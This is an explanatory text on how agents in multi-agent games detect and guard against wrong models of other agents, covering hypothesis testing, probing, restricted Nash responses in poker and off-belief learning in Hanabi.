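An agent can detect a wrong belief by checking whether the other agent behaves as predicted, or by deliberately creating a situation in which rival explanations of the other agent's behavior lead to different predictions. It can also accept that its belief may be wrong and choose actions that would do little harm if it is. OpenAI kept testing for weeks after its agents first did something it had expected them not to do. A program can check its predictions after every move, but only for situations that arise.

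### Testing one hypothesis at a time

In the corridor example, robot A became 99% sure that B was flipping a coin, when B was really repeating left, left, right. The coin-flipper was only the better of the two types on A's list. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test that judges a single hypothesis without comparing it to others. After each move, the program takes four steps:

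1. It draws a move from the probabilities that the hypothesis gives for the situation that has just arisen, and adds this move to a simulated record. It keeps a further set of simulated records, usually 50, in the same way.
2. It scores how well the real record and the first simulated record fit the hypothesis, and takes the difference.
3. It computes the same difference for each of the other simulated records. This shows how large the difference tends to be when the hypothesis is true. The program fits a bell-shaped curve to these values, which may lean to one side.
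4. It rejects the hypothesis if the real difference falls where the curve is less than 1% as high as at its peak.

The difference T averages over all t steps so far and over K scores, each with a weight w:

$$T=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\big[z_k(\text{real moves up to }\tau)-z_k(\text{simulated moves up to }\tau)\big]$$

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three scores to test a hypothesis about another agent's policy. The first divides the probability of each action under the hypothesis by that of the most likely action. The second measures how close the probability of each action is to that of an action drawn from the hypothesis. The third compares how often each action occurs with how often the hypothesis predicts it.

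Whether A can detect its mistake depends on which scores it uses. A coin-flipper gives both moves the same probability, so the first two scores are always 1 and A could never detect the mistake from them. A could detect it from the third, because B goes left two thirds of the time. A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time over thirty meetings, but only about 0.2% of the time over ninety. If B alternated left and right, its move frequencies would also match a fair coin's, and A would need another score, such as how often B repeats its last move.

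In 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, the other agent's action probabilities changed at random, regardless of what the first agent did. The first agent's hypothesis about the other's behaviour was true in half of the interactions. With most combinations of scores, the test made the right decision at close to 100% of steps, whether the agent had 2, 10 or 20 actions. The frequency score alone performed very badly on false hypotheses, because all these behaviours have the same frequencies in the long run. Each check took less than 10 milliseconds.

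An agent that drops its model at the first rejection may drop a correct one, even if its test gives the right answer at most steps. If the test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the agent runs it 100 times on separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. The chance is lower when the agent repeats the test on a growing record, because the checks share data, but it still tends to rise as the agent keeps checking.

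*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) avoids this problem by treating a test as a series of bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to make money, and the chance that the bettor's money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%, however long the betting continues.

Robot A could bet against the coin-flipper in this way. If it suspected only that B goes left two thirds of the time, its stake would grow by a third after each left and shrink by a third after each right. The stake would first pass 100 times its starting value at the 74th meeting. If A suspected the actual cycle and gave each predicted move a probability of 0.9, its stake would pass that mark at the eighth meeting. Both bets protect equally well against false alarms, but how quickly A detects its error depends on whether it has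 thought of the right alternative.

The main test by Gauthier and colleagues checks whether a group of agents is in equilibrium by betting that some player would have earned more with another fixed action. It evaluates each round separately, so it would flag two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate. Either player would have earned 5 instead of 3 by defecting in any single round, even though that player would then lose more in later rounds.

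In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025), players test their beliefs by comparing them with their opponents' average play. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) uses a likelihood-ratio test, which a player can run using only its own belief and observations, without knowing the opponents' payoffs. In both papers, players rarely reject a correct belief or keep a wrong one if they collect enough data between decisions. An agent that rejects its model still needs another one or a cautious default.

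More data does not expose errors about situations that never arise. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also ran their test on agents that react to others, in the 78 games from the study of priors. The test was generally good at accepting true hypotheses but had mixed success at rejecting false ones. Some of these agents were decision trees, in which each branch is a response to something the first agent did. If the first agent never took the action that leads to a branch, the test could not find an error in that branch. The log of ten cooperative rounds is an extreme case. If A tests the hypothesis that B always cooperates, the simulated moves are identical to the real ones, so the difference is exactly zero even if B is grim.

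### The risks of probing

An agent can observe more situations by acting differently. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy made the first agent act at random, the test became much more accurate, especially with decision trees. The test remained fairly inaccurate with neural networks, partly because two different networks may give almost the same probabilities.

The random actions were harmless there because only the test's accuracy mattered. In a real interaction, a probe may change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. For example, if B is grim, defecting to test B changes how B acts afterwards.

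*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of scenarios for testing agents with unfamiliar others, includes two kinds of grim partner. A hair-trigger partner defects permanently after the other agent's first defection, and a two-strikes partner does so after the second. Suppose agent A doesn't know which kind its partner B is, and they have twenty rounds left with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If A cooperates until the last round and then defects, it earns 62 with either kind. If A also defects now to test B, it can earn 64 with a two-strikes partner but at most 24 with a hair-trigger one. The test is worth trying only if A is more than 95% sure that B is a two-strikes partner. *Melting Pot 2.0* also recommends simply cooperating.

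An agent that tests another may also misread the response. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a policy called Prober that defects as a test. If the other player defects in response, Prober concludes that it is uncooperative and defects for the rest of the match. This conclusion would be wrong about tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move, but the mutual defection that followed would seem to confirm it, as in the language-model games.

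When learning agents explore, they also unintentionally test how other agents respond. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies a game in which each player can give up some payoff to give the other a larger benefit. In its version of the grim strategy, a player cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated. When the benefit is four times what the giver gives up and players are patient, even a little exploration makes a pair of grim players unstable.

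Suppose each player slips in 1% of rounds, making the opposite of its intended move. Two grim players will cooperate for about 50 rounds before one of them slips. They then need to slip in the same round to start cooperating again, which happens about once in 10,000 rounds. Two players that use a policy called win-stay, lose-shift recover much faster, because both cooperate again after one round of mutual defection.

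Some partners may tolerate a single probe. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players agree on how often to take each action, but they see only the actions, not the probabilities behind them. If a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that a given player is keeping to the agreement, everyone switches permanently to punishment. Each probe adds to the evidence against the prober, and chance variation in the prober's other actions may add to it too.

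Albrecht and Stone list safe exploration as an open problem. Designers of experiments usually know in advance what they will lose by running each test, but an agent does not know how much it will lose in the long run by provoking a stranger. It can estimate this loss by planning ahead over its list of types, although the number of possible futures soon becomes too large. A safer option is for A to watch how B treats another agent that defects. A loses nothing by watching, but it must assume that B would treat A the same way.

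### Restricted Nash response

An agent that can't safely test its model can still limit its losses if the model is wrong. In any two-player zero-sum game, such as Go, an equilibrium policy is safe, but it may gain little from a weak opponent. A best response to the model gains the most if the model is right but may lose heavily if it is wrong.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, find policies between an equilibrium policy and a best response to the agent's model of its opponent. They solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and otherwise plays as well as it can. The agent's equilibrium policy in this modified game, called a restricted Nash response, is an equilibrium policy of the original game when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

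Suppose a model predicts that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1.

| Policy | Average against the model | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|
| Each move one third of the time (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| Always paper (best response) | 0.40 | −1 |
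| Best response two thirds of the time, equilibrium one third | 0.27 | −0.67 |

The second policy is the restricted Nash response for any p between about 0.56 and 0.83. It earns as much against the model as the random mixture in the last row, with half the worst-case loss, because it sometimes plays rock, which beats the scissors an opponent would use against paper. Johanson and colleagues prove that, in general, no policy with the same or a smaller worst-case loss earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response.

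They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. To model a poker program, they typically watched it play 5 million hands against an opponent that called and raised at random, which produced a wider range of situations than ordinary play. They then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response to the model. For the restricted response, they set p so that the worst-case loss in a simplified version of the game was about 100 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand. For comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 units.

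Each cell below shows the result against the modelled program, then the average against the other seven.

| Program modelled | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| S1399 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 | 68 / 54 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −318 | 293 / 11 | 41 / 58 |
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |

The best responses lost badly against programs they weren't built for. Even A60, a program so weak that it lost to the equilibrium policy by 93, beat every best response built for another program. The restricted responses made a small profit on average against programs they weren't built for, though less than the equilibrium policy did.

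The right choice depends on how likely the model is to be correct. If an agent faces either PsOpti4 or one of the other seven at random, the restricted response is better than the equilibrium policy once the probability of facing PsOpti4 is above about 31%. The pure best response is better than the restricted one only if that probability is above about 80%.

Even a small error in an agent's model of another agent can substantially reduce its payoff. S1239 and S1399 were nearly identical programs, but against S1239, the best response to S1399 earned 75, while the response built for S1239 earned 106. The restricted response to S1399 earned 105 against S1239, and the restricted response to S1239 earned 111.

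To build these models, Johanson and colleagues also had to guess what a program would do in situations where they had not observed it, and they assumed that it would call. A pure best response relies fully on this guess, while a restricted response limits the damage if the guess is false.

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026), the agent builds its model of the opponent during play. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only when the evidence is strong, then tries several values of p. It computes each policy's exact worst-case loss before using it, and plays only policies whose loss is within a fixed limit. A bad model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its expected loss above that limit.

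In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, the budget was 0.15 chips per hand. Against 24 opponents, the agent ended up earning an average of 0.21 chips more per hand than an equilibrium policy. With perfect knowledge of each opponent, it would have earned 1.17 more. A random mixture of best response and equilibrium earned 0.23 more, slightly better than the agent, but could have lost 2.04 to a well-prepared opponent. In another test, the opponent pretended to be weak and then exploited the agent's response. This cost the agent 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 without a budget.

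This caution makes the agent learn slowly. After 800 hands, it had begun to exploit only 1 of 12 opponents that made small errors across many situations, and after 5,000 hands, only 7. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made serious mistakes only in a situation that rarely arose. A perfect exploiter would have won at least 1.3 chips per hand from each, but the agent gained nothing in 800 hands. The method also requires a game small enough for the agent to compute the exact worst case.

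### Off-belief learning

In cooperative games, agents often risk wrongly assuming that a partner shares their conventions, as when separately trained Hanabi agents interpret the same hint differently. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to train agents to interpret a partner's past moves without assuming that they follow conventions.

During training, the agent assumes that everyone has acted at random so far and that everyone will follow the new policy from now on. If its partner tells it that a card is green, it learns only that the card is green, because a random player would have been just as likely to give the hint whatever other cards it saw. But the agent can still plan on its partner making good use of the hints it gives. The value it assigns to having seen a history h is

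$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B_0(h)}\big[V_1(s)\big]$$

Here B₀(h) gives the probability of each possible situation s if all past moves were random, and V₁(s) is the expected score from s if everyone follows the new policy. In practice, a neural network generates a possible hand for the agent, and the program simulates the next moves from that hand instead of the real one.

A small game shows what the agent gains and loses. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. She can also end the game for 1 point.

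Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code. They score 10 with their own partners, but with partners from other runs they score 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise, because half the runs learned the opposite code. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and score 5 with either kind of partner. A level-1 player, which expects Bob to guess at random, ends the game.

Hu and colleagues also repeated the procedure, so that a level-2 agent interprets past moves as if a level-1 off-belief agent had made them, and so on for higher levels. The results below are from two-player Hanabi, where the highest possible score is 25. The self-play agents came from earlier work that used a different network, so their scores are not directly comparable. The "other-play" method prevents agents from forming conventions that depend on arbitrary labels, such as the names of colours.

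| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained agent | With an imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.80 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 |

The level-1 agent loses about 3 points with a familiar partner because it ignores what the partner's choices imply. Higher-level agents recover most of those points by assuming more about the partner, but their assumptions don't fit every partner. When paired with one agent that used number hints as its convention, off-belief agents scored 15.99 at level 2 and only 14.46 at level 4. Other-play agents, which tended to share that convention, scored 22.81 with the same partner.

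Off-belief agents also don't learn a new partner's conventions during a game, although people often do. Mirakhor's BEACON takes almost the opposite approach by learning conventions from recorded games, so it depends on the recordings containing the right conventions.

Off-belief learning wouldn't have helped the two robots choose sides in their corridor. When both move at once and there are no past moves to interpret, off-belief learning is the same as self-play, so one training run may learn to keep left while another learns to keep right. Training the robots as if one moved first would solve this, but both developers would have to choose the same order.

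### Which errors each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Error it addresses | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis test | The true policy is missing from the agent's list, and the difference shows in ordinary play | A model that passes is also right about situations that have not arisen |
| Probing | Several policies fit the same record | The other agent's reaction won't cost more than the knowledge is worth |
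| Restricted Nash response | The model is wrong for any reason, including deception, in a two-player zero-sum game | The opponent has no moves or payoffs that the agent has left out of the game |
| Off-belief learning | The partner does not share the agent's conventions | The partner will respond sensibly to literal information |

Developers can also agree on priors or restrict what an agent can believe, but both methods still rely on an assumption chosen in advance.

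A has to assume something about B's policy, because any record of B's behavior perfectly fits some policy that acts differently than A predicts in the next new situation. A probe shows what B does in one more situation, but the same problem remains for the next one. If B forgives one defection, A knows that B is not a hair-trigger player but doesn't know whether B would forgive a second.

A can avoid predicting B at all by preparing for the worst, but outside zero-sum games this can greatly reduce its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the policy with the best guaranteed payoff is to defect in every round, which earns at least 1 point each time. If both players do this, they each get 1 point per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. To earn more, A has to risk cooperating before it knows how B will respond.
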